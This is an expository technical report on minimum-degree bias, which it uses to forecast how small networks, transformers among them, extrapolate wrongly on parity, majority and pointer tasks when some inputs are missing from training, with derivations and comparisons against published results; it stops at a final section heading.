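# Minimum-degree bias as a predictor of failed extrapolation in arithmetic and logical tasks

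## Background: how polynomial degree turns a gap in the training data into a forecast

Minimum-degree bias is the tendency of some neural networks to learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits their training data when some possible inputs are missing from that data. Where the tendency holds, researchers can calculate before training which wrong answer the network will give on the missing inputs. The idea applies to tasks with an exact rule, such as logic and arithmetic. Almost all the evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks of this kind. Many of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but the results do not support claims about large language models.

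Two-bit parity is the smallest example. The input consists of two bits, x₀ and x₁, each equal to +1 or −1, and the target (the rule the network should learn) is their product x₀x₁. The product is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ, so this is "exclusive or" in another notation. Suppose the training data contain all four possible inputs except (−1, −1). The table compares the target with two other functions.

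| Input (x₀, x₁) | In training? | x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | ¾x₀x₁ + ¼x₀ + ¼x₁ − ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | no | +1 | −3 | 0 |

All three functions fit the training data perfectly, and so do infinitely many others, because the value in the bottom row can be any number. A function that agrees with the target on every training input is an interpolator, whatever it does on the withheld inputs. More examples of the same three patterns would not distinguish between the interpolators.

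Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) turned this situation into a general test in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. The training data cover every input outside the gap, the network fits them with zero error, and the test draws inputs uniformly from the gap. A wrong answer therefore cannot result from too small a training sample or a network too weak to fit it. It depends on which interpolator the training procedure reaches. The researchers study gaps because logic and arithmetic allow far more combinations of symbols than a training set can represent well. In one example, a network learns a voting rule from a polarised group of voters and must then apply it to an unpolarised one. The work first appeared in 2023 at the machine-learning conference ICML, where it won an Outstanding Paper award, and the 2024 journal version added further proofs and experiments.

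In most experiments the input also includes bits that the target ignores, and the ambient dimension d counts all the bits, relevant or not. With d = 15, leaving out the pattern (−1, −1) on two chosen bits removes 8,192 of the 32,768 possible inputs, and an interpolator can take any values on those 8,192.

### Functions of bits as polynomials

Ranking the interpolators by degree requires a standard way to write each of them as a polynomial. For bits of plus or minus 1 there is exactly one. Since x² = 1 for such a bit, squares and higher powers disappear, and every function becomes a weighted sum of products of distinct bits:

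f(x) = Σ f̂(T) χ_T(x), where χ_T(x) is the product of the bits in the set T.

The sum, called the Fourier-Walsh expansion, runs over every subset T of the d bits, including the empty set, whose product is the constant 1. The workshop notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove by counting that the expansion is unique. There are as many products as dimensions in the space of functions, so the products form a basis. The coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f(x)χ_T(x) over all 2ᵈ inputs.

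The majority vote of three bits has the expansion ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The coefficient of x₁ is the average of the product of x₁ and the majority over all eight inputs. The two agree on six inputs and disagree on two, so the coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = ½.

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term of its expansion. The majority function on three bits has degree 3, the parity x₀x₁ has degree 2, and x₀ + x₁ − 1 has degree 1.

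Different functions can have the same degree, so Abbe and colleagues use a finer measure, the degree profile. It lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down. Majority of three, for example, has profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0), with entries for degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0. Profiles are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry that differs. In the table above, the target has profile (1, 0, 0), the mixed function in the last column has (9/16, 1/8, 1/16), and x₀ + x₁ − 1 has (0, 2, 1). The last profile is the smallest because its first entry is zero, even though its entries have the largest sum. A function with a low profile can therefore still have outputs of large magnitude, such as the −3 in the table.

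The minimum-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the smallest degree profile. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is a frozen bit, meaning that it has the same value, here +1, in every training example. Both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit the training data and have degree 2. Only the second is the minimum-degree interpolator, because the first contains the product x₁x₂ where x₂ would be enough.

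Only one interpolator can have the smallest profile. Suppose that two different interpolators, g and h, shared it. Their average (g + h)/2 would also match every training input. Above the highest degree at which any of their coefficients differ, the average has the same coefficients as g and h. At that degree it has less squared mass than they do, because for unequal numbers a and b the square of the average is less than the average of the squares by (a − b)²/4. The average would then have a smaller profile than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction. For example, suppose two bits x₀ and x₁ are always equal in training and the target is x₀ + x₁. Then 2x₀ and 2x₁ are also interpolators, each with mass 4 at degree 1, but their average is x₀ + x₁, with mass 2. Because the minimum is unique, there is a single forecast for each withheld input, and researchers cannot pick a convenient one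 afterwards.

### From the gap to the forecast

The recipe has three steps.

1. Write the gap as a polynomial equation that is true on every training input and false on every withheld one.
2. Use the equation to replace high-degree terms in the target's expansion with lower-degree ones.
3. Evaluate the resulting polynomial on the withheld inputs. Its value there is the minimum-degree forecast.

For two-bit parity, at least one of the bits is +1 in every training example, so

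(1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0.

Multiplying out gives 1 − x₀ − x₁ + x₀x₁ = 0, so x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1 throughout the training data. The right-hand side has degree 1 and is the minimum-degree interpolator. On the withheld input (−1, −1) it gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, but the correct value is +1. The forecast is wrong in both size and sign, so keeping only the sign of the output would still give the wrong answer.

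Starting from (+1, +1), where the output is +1, flipping either bit alone lowers the output by 2. In a function without a product term, the effects of the two flips add, so flipping both lowers the output by 4, to −3. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, the training data map (0, 0) to 0 and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to 1. Ordinary addition fits all three examples, and the minimum-degree forecast for (1, 1) is 2, whereas exclusive-or gives 0.

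In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) start from the same equation and point out that if one factor is always 1, the training data contain no real multiplication from which a network could learn the product. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) draw the case as three labelled points in a plane, with a simple boundary that separates them correctly but puts the fourth corner on the wrong side. The standard transformers they trained scored 0% on that corner.

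Other gaps lead to other equations. The following table gives the replacements for several of the gaps that Abbe and colleagues discuss.

| What always holds in training | Equation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ is +1 | x₀ − 1 = 0 | x₀ becomes 1 |
| x₀ and x₁ are equal | x₀ − x₁ = 0 | x₀x₁ becomes 1; x₀ or x₁ without the other becomes ½(x₀ + x₁) |
| x₀, x₁ and x₂ multiply to +1 | x₀x₁x₂ − 1 = 0 | x₀x₁ becomes x₂, and likewise for the other pairs |
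| x₀ and x₁ are never both −1 | (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0 | x₀x₁ becomes x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| x₀, x₁ and x₂ are never all −1 | (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0 | x₀x₁x₂ becomes x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1 |

The first row omits the frozen bit. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a short proof that omitting a frozen bit is always correct. Replacing the bit with 1 leaves every training value unchanged and lowers the degree profile of any interpolator that contained it.

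The forecast in the third row is exactly the negative of the target on every withheld input. The target, one of those that Abbe and colleagues study, is x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, and the training inputs are restricted to those where x₀x₁x₂ = 1. The replacements turn the target into the degree-1 forecast x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁. On the withheld inputs the three bits multiply to −1, so x₀x₁ equals −x₂, x₁x₂ equals −x₀ and x₂x₀ equals −x₁, which reverses the sign of every term. For example, at (−1, +1, +1) the target is −3.75 and the forecast is +3.75.

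The last two rows are instances of a general result. When training leaves out a single pattern on k bits, the equation contains the product of all k bits plus terms of lower degree, each with coefficient +1 or −1. Abbe and colleagues prove that replacing that product wherever it occurs in the target yields the minimum-degree interpolator. For more complicated gaps, replacement by hand can stop too early. In the second row, for example, replacing x₁ with x₀ gives 2x₀ instead of x₀ + x₁. The general method is to find polynomials v₁, …, vₙ whose common zeros are exactly the training inputs. Every interpolator then has the form f + g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ for some functions g₁, …, gₙ. One then chooses these functions to minimise the squared mass at the highest degree, then at the next, and so on. Each stage is a quadratic minimisation in the coefficients, which a computer can solve.

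### Leakage

A trained network need not land exactly on the minimum-degree interpolator. For two-bit parity, every interpolator that depends only on the two bits has the form

(1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + αx₀x₁,

where Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. It is the weight on the true target. At α = 0 the function is the minimum-degree interpolator, and at α = 1 it is the target itself. To measure α in a trained network, one computes the coefficient of x₀x₁ in the function that the network has learned, by the averaging rule given above.

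On the withheld input the mixture outputs −3 + 4α, so its squared error is 16(1 − α)². The output is negative until α passes ¾, the value in the last column of the first table. A network could therefore learn much of the product term and still give the wrong sign every time, so leakage is more informative than accuracy, which would be 0% at both α = 0 and α = 0.7.

When the gap is larger, the formula covers only some of the functions that fit the training data. Suppose the target also depends on a third bit, and training leaves out one pattern on the first two. Interpolators on those three bits then have two free values, one for each setting of the third bit, so they form a two-dimensional family. The mixtures of the target and the minimum-degree interpolator form only a line in that family, and a network could learn an interpolator that is not on the line.

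### Why low degree is the expected outcome

The clearest reason to expect low degree comes from the random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the output weights a₁, …, a_N. Each first-layer unit computes a random weighted sum of the input bits, with weights of typical size 1/√d, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting with all output weights at zero, ends at the interpolator with the smallest norm ‖a‖. A product of k bits enters a unit mainly through a product of k of these small weights, so its squared coefficient there is of order 1/dᵏ. Building a degree-k term of fixed size from such units therefore requires a squared norm ‖a‖² of at least order dᵏ, and a degree-2 term requires roughly d times the squared norm of a degree-1 term. When d is large, the interpolator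 with the smallest norm is the one with the least mass at the highest degree, then at the next highest, which is the ordering of the degree profile.

Setting all the unknown constants in these orders of magnitude to 1 gives a numerical example of the trade-off for two-bit parity. In a mixture with leakage α, the product term then adds α²d² to the total penalty, the two single bits add 2(1 − α)²d, and the constant adds (1 − α)². The total is smallest at α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)², which is 0.56 for d = 2, 0.12 for d = 15 and 0.05 for d = 40. The real constants depend on the activation, so only the direction of the change is reliable: the best α falls as d grows.

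Abbe and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the argument exact under several conditions. The target must depend on a fixed number of bits, and the gap must concern only those bits. The ambient dimension and the number of random units must both grow without limit. The activation must also give the units terms of every degree k up to the number of relevant bits, at the full strength of order 1/dᵏ. Polynomials such as (1 + z)ᵏ meet this last condition up to degree k. Plain squaring, z², does not, because it expresses single bits as weakly as pairs, so single bits no longer require a smaller norm. The common ReLU activation, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, leads to a weaker form of the bias. When all the conditions hold, the smallest-norm solution converges to the minimum-degree interpolator, and the leakage goes to zero. Pushkin and colleagues show that the result does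 not extend in general to inputs with more than two values.

The theorem does not cover transformers, because training changes all of their layers, so the case for minimum-degree bias in transformers rests on experiments. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds some theoretical support by deriving an upper bound on the gap between a transformer's training error and its test error. The bound applies to functions of bits whose polynomials have few terms, and it grows with the number of terms and the cube of their degree. This is consistent with high-degree functions being harder for transformers to learn, but the bound does not identify which interpolator a transformer reaches when part of the input space is missing from the training data.

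## One frozen bit: the forecast error equals the bit's influence

The simplest gap leaves out every input in which one chosen bit, xₖ, is −1. Training then covers exactly half of all inputs, and xₖ is frozen at +1. The minimum-degree interpolator is the target with xₖ set to 1, so the forecast is that the network will ignore the bit and, on a withheld input, give the answer that would be correct if xₖ were +1.

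### The size of the error

To calculate the error, separate the terms of the target that contain xₖ from those that do not:

f(x) = g(x) + xₖh(x),

where neither g nor h contains xₖ. The minimum-degree interpolator is g + h. On the withheld inputs xₖ is −1, so the target equals g − h and the forecast differs from it by 2h. The squared error is 4h².

The next step is to average h² over the withheld half. When one multiplies out the square, the product of two different terms averages to zero, and each term times itself leaves its squared coefficient. The average is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients of h, which are the coefficients of the target's terms that contain xₖ. This sum is the Boolean influence of the bit:

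Infₖ(f) = Σ f̂(T)², over all sets T that contain k.

The mean squared error on the withheld half is 4 Infₖ(f).

If the target's outputs are always +1 or −1, the influence is also a probability. Flipping xₖ changes the output by 2|h|, so h² is 1 where the flip changes the answer and 0 elsewhere. The average of h² is the fraction of inputs on which the bit decides the answer. Bun's lecture notes *Influence and Stability* (2022) call the bit "pivotal" at such an input. *Hypercontractivity and its applications* (2011) traces the mathematical analysis of these functions to work on voting, where each bit is a voter. For a frozen bit, the forecast is wrong exactly where the bit is pivotal, so the share of wrong answers on the withheld half equals the influence. For targets with other output values, the influence is not a probability and can exceed 1.

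The majority of three bits, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), is an example. Suppose x₃ is always +1 in training. Two terms contain x₃, with coefficients ½ and −½, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Setting x₃ to 1 gives the forecast ½(x₁ + x₂ + 1 − x₁x₂).

| Withheld input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Target | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, −1) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| (+1, −1, −1) | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | −1 | +1 | 4 |
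| (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The forecast always treats the third vote as +1, so it is wrong whenever the other two voters disagree. The mean squared error is 2, four times the influence.

The factor of four depends on how researchers report the error. Averaging over all inputs instead of the withheld half divides the result by two, because the error on the training half is zero. The half-squared loss, ½(f − prediction)², divides it by two again.

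| | Average over withheld inputs | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 Infₖ | 2 Infₖ |
| Half-squared error | 2 Infₖ | Infₖ |

In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) use the half-squared error over all inputs, which makes the forecast error equal to the bit's influence. They introduced the hypothesis that gradient descent favours low-degree functions on logical tasks, and their later work extended it from one frozen bit to gaps of any shape. They relate the hypothesis to spectral bias, the earlier finding that networks learning functions of continuous inputs fit the low frequencies first. For bits, they propose that the network learns a product without xₖ faster than the same product multiplied by xₖ. The two products are equal on every training input, so once the shorter one fits the data, the network has no remaining error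 from which to learn the longer one.

### Pointer value retrieval

The 2022 experiments mostly used pointer value retrieval, a task in which one part of the input determines which other part matters. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task to test whether networks can follow an instruction contained in the input. In the simplest version, the input is a row of eleven digits. The first digit is the pointer. A pointer of 3, for example, selects the fifth digit from the left as the answer. In harder versions, the pointer selects several neighbouring digits, and the answer is a function of all of them, such as the last digit of their sum.

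Zhang and colleagues tested networks on pointer tasks with some combinations withheld from training, and the networks failed on the missing combinations in one test but not in another. In the first test, the input was a two-by-two block of handwritten digits, with the pointer at the top left. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions during training, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right. Two image-recognition networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data but scored below chance on the missing combinations. When the pointer selected the top right, the correct training answer had never been 1, 2 or 3, and the networks had learned to give those answers very low scores. The other test used rows of digits and withheld particular sequences from the selected window, including all six orderings of 0, 1 and 2. Networks that trained successfully answered these cases with 100% accuracy.

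The binary version that Abbe and colleagues used has p pointer bits followed by 2ᵖ value bits. The pointer, read as a binary number, selects the value bit where the window starts. Counting begins at zero, so pointer bits 101, which represent 5, start the window at the sixth value bit. The researchers froze only value bits, one at a time. They argue that this preserves the purpose of the original benchmark, because the network still sees the missing combinations in other windows and could apply the same rule to the window with the frozen bit.

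### Measured error against influence

The main experiment had 3 pointer bits and 8 value bits, and the answer was the majority vote in a window of three. Windows near the end of the input contained only the one or two bits that remained, and a tie gave 0. The researchers trained three kinds of network:

- a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, here with four hidden layers of 512, 1,024, 512 and 64 units;
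- a transformer with 12 layers;
- an MLP-Mixer with 12 layers, which resembles a transformer but uses small MLPs instead of attention to combine information from different positions.

They froze each of the eight value bits in turn, repeated each experiment 40 times and averaged the errors.

The influence varies with position because some bits belong to more windows than others. Each bit in a three-bit majority has influence ½, and the pointer selects each window with probability 1/8. The first value bit belongs to one window, so its influence is 1/16, or 0.0625. The third belongs to three windows and has influence 3/16, or 0.1875. The last value bit has the highest influence, about 0.22, partly because it alone decides the answer when the window starts at that bit. The errors of the MLP and the transformer were close to the influence at every position. The MLP-Mixer's errors followed the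 same pattern but were higher.

A matching average error is limited evidence, because many interpolators have the same average. Abbe and colleagues also tracked individual coefficients during training with the third value bit frozen. This bit appears on its own in the target with coefficient 0.1875. A network can reproduce that contribution in training with either the bit itself or a constant. The MLP and the transformer mostly learned the constant, and they also learned the lower-degree version of the other tracked terms more strongly. The MLP-Mixer learned the constant and the single bit to about the same extent.

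A larger version had 4 pointer bits and 16 value bits. Its windows wrapped around to the first value bit, so every value bit had the same influence and the researchers needed to freeze only one. The table gives the mean errors and 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs of each experiment.

| Function of the window | Window length | Influence | MLP | Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
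| Minimum | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.062 ± 0.004 | 0.068 ± 0.006 | 0.118 ± 0.016 |
| Parity | 3 | 0.1875 | 0.206 ± 0.004 | 0.198 ± 0.015 | 0.329 ± 0.017 |
| Majority | 3 | 0.0938 | 0.099 ± 0.004 | 0.095 ± 0.001 | 0.194 ± 0.022 |
| Majority | 4 | 0.0469 | 0.051 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.094 ± 0.019 |

The MLP and transformer errors are all within 10% of the influence, although the influence varies by a factor of four. The MLP-Mixer's errors are about twice the influence. These runs used the Adam optimiser and the main experiment used stochastic gradient descent, so the match does not depend on one training method. The random-feature theorem applies when most input bits are irrelevant, but all of them matter in these tasks, so the match also appeared outside the theorem's conditions.

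### Where the match was loose

With 3 pointer bits and windows that wrapped around, all three architectures, including the MLP-Mixer, had errors close to the influence, as forecast, across a range of window lengths. For parity with a window of four, however, the MLP and the MLP-Mixer did not fully learn even the training half.

Abbe and colleagues also tried two targets without pointers. The first was x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + … + 10x₁₀x₁₁, for which the influence ranges from 1 for x₁ to 181 for x₁₀. The MLP and the transformer again matched the influence, and the MLP-Mixer followed its trend less closely. The second was the 14-bit staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, in which each term multiplies the previous one by one more bit. Only the MLP matched the influence closely on this target. The transformer's coefficients showed a weaker preference for terms without the frozen bit. In later frozen-bit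 experiments, the strength of this preference in transformers also depended on the type of attention and the number of irrelevant bits.

More generally, if a network fits the training half exactly, its half-squared error over all inputs is the average of (q − h)², where q is the function that multiplies xₖ in what the network has learned. If the network ignores the bit, q is zero and the error equals the influence. If it learns the target, q equals h and the error is zero. Moving q part of the way from zero to h gives an error below the influence. The MLP-Mixer's larger errors on pointer tasks must therefore mean that it either attached the frozen bit to the wrong terms or did not fit the training half exactly. For parity, the MLP-Mixer's error of 0.329 was higher than the 0.25 that a network would get by fitting the training half and answering 0 on every withheld input.

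In linear regression, when xₖ is always +1, gradient descent makes identical updates to the constant and to the weight on xₖ, so from small starting values each ends with half of their combined total. Abbe and colleagues considered the target 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − … + 12x₁₁. If x₁₁ is frozen, the constant and the weight on x₁₁ add up to 13, and regression assigns 6.5 to each. The error is 30.25, while ignoring the bit gives an error of 12² = 144. In linear networks with several layers, adding layers or reducing the initial weights moved the errors from the regression values towards the influence, so in this case a stronger preference for low degree made extrapolation worse.

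Abbe and colleagues (2024) prove that the learned coefficient of the frozen bit goes to zero as the initial weights shrink. The proof covers two-layer fully connected linear networks, under a condition on the relative size of the initial weights, and "diagonal" linear networks of two or more layers, in which each input bit has its own chain of weights. The coefficient vanishes because the constant in the last layer changes at full speed from the start, while updates to the weights on the frozen bit are proportional to other weights that are still small. The constant therefore fits most of the combined total before the frozen bit can contribute.

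### A different bias could recover the target

Low degree is only one meaning of "simple", and Abbe and colleagues use a four-bit pointer task to show that another meaning would favour the correct answer. The first bit is the pointer. If x₁ = +1 the answer is x₂x₃, and if x₁ = −1 it is x₃x₄. As a polynomial, the target is

½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

Suppose x₂ is always +1 in training. Two terms contain x₂, each with a coefficient of size ½, so its influence is ½. The minimum-degree interpolator gives x₃ when x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ = −1. It has a lower degree profile than the target, but it needs two rules, one for copying a bit and one for multiplying a pair. The target needs only one, multiplying the two bits in the selected window. A network biased toward the shortest description, or one that processed all windows the same way, could learn this rule from the window without the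 frozen bit and apply it to the other window. It would then answer correctly on the withheld half.

The 2022 paper leaves open how to give a network such a preference. In 2024, Abbe and colleagues tried one method on a different target, the sum of all products of three neighbouring bits in a circle of 15. The training data left out the pattern in which the first three bits are all −1. The researchers added a penalty to the training loss whenever reordering the input bits changed the transformer's output. The penalty reduced the average error from 8.14 to 0.95, and the network recovered most of the coefficient of the missing three-bit product. The method was crude because it penalised changes under every reordering, while the target stays the same only under some, such as rotations of the circle. The researchers also chose the penalty knowing that the target was symmetric, so the experiment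 does not show that a network would find the symmetry on its own.

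## Parity and majority with a withheld bit pattern

Freezing a bit removes one of its two values from the training data. Training data can instead omit only a combination of values, so every bit still takes both values. The minimum-degree interpolator then replaces a product of bits with a sum of lower-degree terms, which can fall far outside the range of correct answers on the withheld inputs. Researchers can therefore check the size of a network's error as well as the sign of its answer.

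Abbe and colleagues studied four tasks of this kind in a 2024 article, and Ma and colleagues repeated all four in August 2026. One is the two-bit parity task from the Background, where the forecast is −3 and the correct answer is +1. The others are a majority vote, a sum of fifteen triple products, and a weighted sum of three pairs.

### Forecasts for three more tasks

**Majority.** The target is ½(x₀ + x₁ + x₂ − x₀x₁x₂), and training leaves out every input in which x₀ and x₁ are both −1. As in two-bit parity, x₀x₁ equals x₀ + x₁ − 1 throughout the training data. Multiplying both sides by x₂ turns the triple product into x₀x₂ + x₁x₂ − x₂, so the minimum-degree interpolator is

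½(x₀ + x₁ + 2x₂ − x₀x₂ − x₁x₂).

It has degree 2, one less than the target. On the withheld inputs it simplifies to 2x₂ − 1.

| Withheld input (x₀, x₁, x₂) | Target | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −3 | 4 |

These values can be derived by fixing the third vote, x₂. When x₂ is +1, every training input has a majority of +1, so the forecast for the missing corner is also +1, which has the wrong sign. When x₂ is −1, the three training examples are the same as in two-bit parity, so the forecast is again −3, but here the sign is correct. Accuracy measured by sign alone should therefore be 50% on the withheld inputs.

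**Cyclic triples.** This is the target from the symmetry-penalty experiment, x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₄x₀x₁, and training leaves out the inputs in which x₀, x₁ and x₂ are all −1. Only the first of the fifteen products contains all three of these bits, so it is the only one that changes. Its replacement, from the table in the Background, is

x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1.

The function still has degree 3 because of the other fourteen products, but its squared mass at degree 3 falls from 15 to 14. On every withheld input, the replacement equals 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and the product it replaces equals −1, so the forecast is 8 too high whatever the other twelve bits are.

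**Weighted pairs.** The target is x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, and training uses only inputs where the three bits multiply to +1. On the withheld half, the forecast is the negative of the target (see Background), so the error on each input is twice the target's value. The target's average squared value is 1 + 1.25² + 1.5² = 4.8125, so the mean squared error is 4 × 4.8125 = 19.25.

| Task | Share of inputs withheld | Forecast minus target | Squared error on withheld inputs | Squared error over all inputs |
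|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | 1/4 | −4 | 16 | 4 |
| Majority | 1/4 | +2 or −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Cyclic triples | 1/8 | +8 | 64 | 8 |
| Weighted pairs | 1/2 | −2 × target | 19.25 | 9.625 |

### Reading the learned function from its coefficients

Abbe and colleagues trained encoder transformers, in which every input position can exchange information with every other. The inputs had 15 bits, most of them irrelevant to the target in three of the four tasks. The training set contained every input outside the gap: 24,576 for parity and majority, 28,672 for cyclic triples and 16,384 for weighted pairs. The researchers ran each experiment with ten random seeds and calculated the coefficients of the function each network learned.

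The target and the minimum-degree interpolator differ in these coefficients, among others:

| Task | Term | Coefficient in the target | Coefficient in the minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | x₀x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Two-bit parity | x₀ and x₁, each | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | x₀x₁x₂ | −½ | 0 |
| Majority | x₀x₂ and x₁x₂, each | 0 | −½ |
| Cyclic triples | x₀x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Cyclic triples | x₀x₁, x₁x₂ and x₂x₀, each | 0 | 1 |
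| Weighted pairs | x₀x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted pairs | x₂ | 0 | 1 |

A network that failed for an unrelated reason, such as noisy outputs on unfamiliar inputs, would be unlikely to acquire a coefficient near 1 on x₀x₁ in the cyclic task. From these measurements, Abbe and colleagues concluded that the transformers they tested learned the minimum-degree interpolator when the target depended on few bits. The cyclic target depends on all fifteen bits, so neither that conclusion nor the theorem for random-feature models covers it. The average squared error on this target was still close to the forecast, at 8.14 compared with 8.

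### A second set of transformers: accuracy

Ma and colleagues built on the code that Abbe and colleagues released. They trained transformers with four layers and three attention heads per layer for 90 passes through the data, using the Adam optimiser. Their main change was to lower the learning rate on a schedule during training. The table gives the standard transformer's means and standard deviations over five random seeds. Weighted pairs has no accuracy figure because its outputs are not whole numbers.

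| Task | Accuracy on training side | Forecast accuracy on withheld inputs | Measured accuracy on withheld inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority | 100% | 50% | 60.1 ± 22.3% |
| Cyclic triples | 93.6 ± 4.2% | 0% | 4.1 ± 5.1% |

The paper does not define accuracy. The forecasts in the table assume that an answer is correct when the possible output nearest to it is the right one. For parity and majority, whose only outputs are +1 and −1, this means checking the sign. In the cyclic task, the outputs are odd whole numbers from −15 to 15, and a forecast that is 8 too high is always wrong. If only the sign counted, the minimum-degree interpolator would score 43% on this task, because adding 8 changes the sign only when the target is between −7 and −1.

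The results of a modified transformer that solved the cyclic task support the first definition. In all five runs, it scored 99.24% on both the training side and the withheld side, which is exactly the share of inputs on each side whose target is between −9 and 9. The most likely explanation is that the measure compares values and mishandles the rarest ones.

The majority result is closer to the forecast than its average suggests. Four runs at 50% and one at 100% would give a mean of 60.0% and a standard deviation of 22.4%, almost exactly the published numbers. In that case, four networks would have produced the same signs as the minimum-degree interpolator, and the fifth would have learned the majority rule well enough to get every sign right.

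The leakage formula predicts this all-or-nothing pattern. A mixture with weight α on the target outputs 1 − 2α on the withheld input (−1, −1, +1) and −3 + 2α on (−1, −1, −1). The second value is negative for every α up to 1. The first becomes negative once α passes ½, which raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. In two-bit parity the jump comes at α = ¾, and in the cyclic task the error of 8(1 − α) falls below 1 when α passes 7/8. The same amount of leakage can therefore leave parity and the cyclic task at 0% and bring majority to 100%.

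### The errors are smaller than the forecast

Ma and colleagues also report the networks' squared errors but do not compare them with the error the minimum-degree interpolator would make. The comparison below was calculated for this report from their published losses.

For a function on the line between the minimum-degree interpolator and the target, every error on the withheld inputs shrinks by the factor 1 − α. The squared error therefore equals the forecast error times (1 − α)², and

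α = 1 − √(measured error ÷ forecast error).

For parity this gives 1 − √(1.41 ÷ 4) = 0.41.

| Task | Inputs averaged | Forecast error | Measured error | Implied leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | all | 4 | 1.41 ± 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Majority | all | 1 | 0.35 ± 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Cyclic triples | all | 8 | 4.00 ± 2.48 | 0.29 |
| Weighted pairs | withheld | 19.25 | 14.98 ± 0.26 | 0.12 |

On weighted pairs, the forecast matches both the sign and the size of the networks' outputs well. Outputs on the withheld half were about −0.76 times the correct values, compared with a forecast of −1 times. On two-bit parity, the forecast had the right sign in every run but the wrong size. The output for (−1, −1) was about −1.4, a little less than halfway from the forecast of −3 to the correct value of +1.

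These leakage values depend on three assumptions. The first is that the test inputs for parity, majority and cyclic triples were a uniform sample of all 32,768 inputs. The paper describes the loss as the overall squared error on the test set but does not state how many test inputs came from the gap. If inputs from the gap made up an eighth of the parity test set instead of a quarter, the forecast error would be 2 and the implied leakage only 0.16. The weighted-pairs value does not depend on this assumption, because the paper gives the error on withheld inputs separately.

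One published result suggests the concern is real. A modified transformer on the parity task had a mean accuracy of 80.00 ± 44.72% on withheld inputs, which means four runs scored 100% and one scored 0%. If accuracy depends only on the sign of the output, the failed run had a squared error of at least 1 on every withheld input. With uniform test inputs, that run's loss would be at least 0.25, and the average over five runs would be at least 0.05. The published average is 0.029, so either the test set contained fewer withheld inputs than a uniform sample would, or the accuracy measure required more than the correct sign.

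The second assumption is that the networks fitted the training side exactly. They did so on parity, majority and weighted pairs, where accuracy was 100% or the training-side loss was below 0.001. On cyclic triples they missed 6% of the training-side answers, and these errors must account for some of the loss of 4.00. The third assumption is that the learned functions lie on the line between the two polynomials. Any departure from the line adds to the squared error, as does variation between runs, because squaring gives the worst runs more weight. If the sampling assumption holds, all three effects make the table's values lower bounds on the true average leakage.

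The rough penalty calculation from the Background, which set all unknown constants to 1, offers a partial explanation for the differences between tasks. With 15 bits, it gives a leakage of 0.12 for parity and 0.06 for weighted pairs. Replacing the product in parity takes two single bits and a constant, which gives the low-degree solution a higher penalty. In weighted pairs, each pair becomes one single bit with a coefficient of the same size. The measured values for these two tasks are ranked the same way but are two to three times as large. But for cyclic triples, the calculation gives 0.18, the highest of the four tasks, while the measured value is the second lowest. The formula is for random-feature models and evidently captures only part of what these transformers do.

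The two groups' results also differ on the cyclic task. The error of 8.14 in the earlier experiments implies no leakage, while the later networks averaged half the forecast and varied widely between runs. Abbe and colleagues found that larger learning rates lead to more leakage, so the training schedule may explain the difference, but neither group ran the comparison needed to test this.

### Parity accuracy cannot distinguish low degree from logical AND

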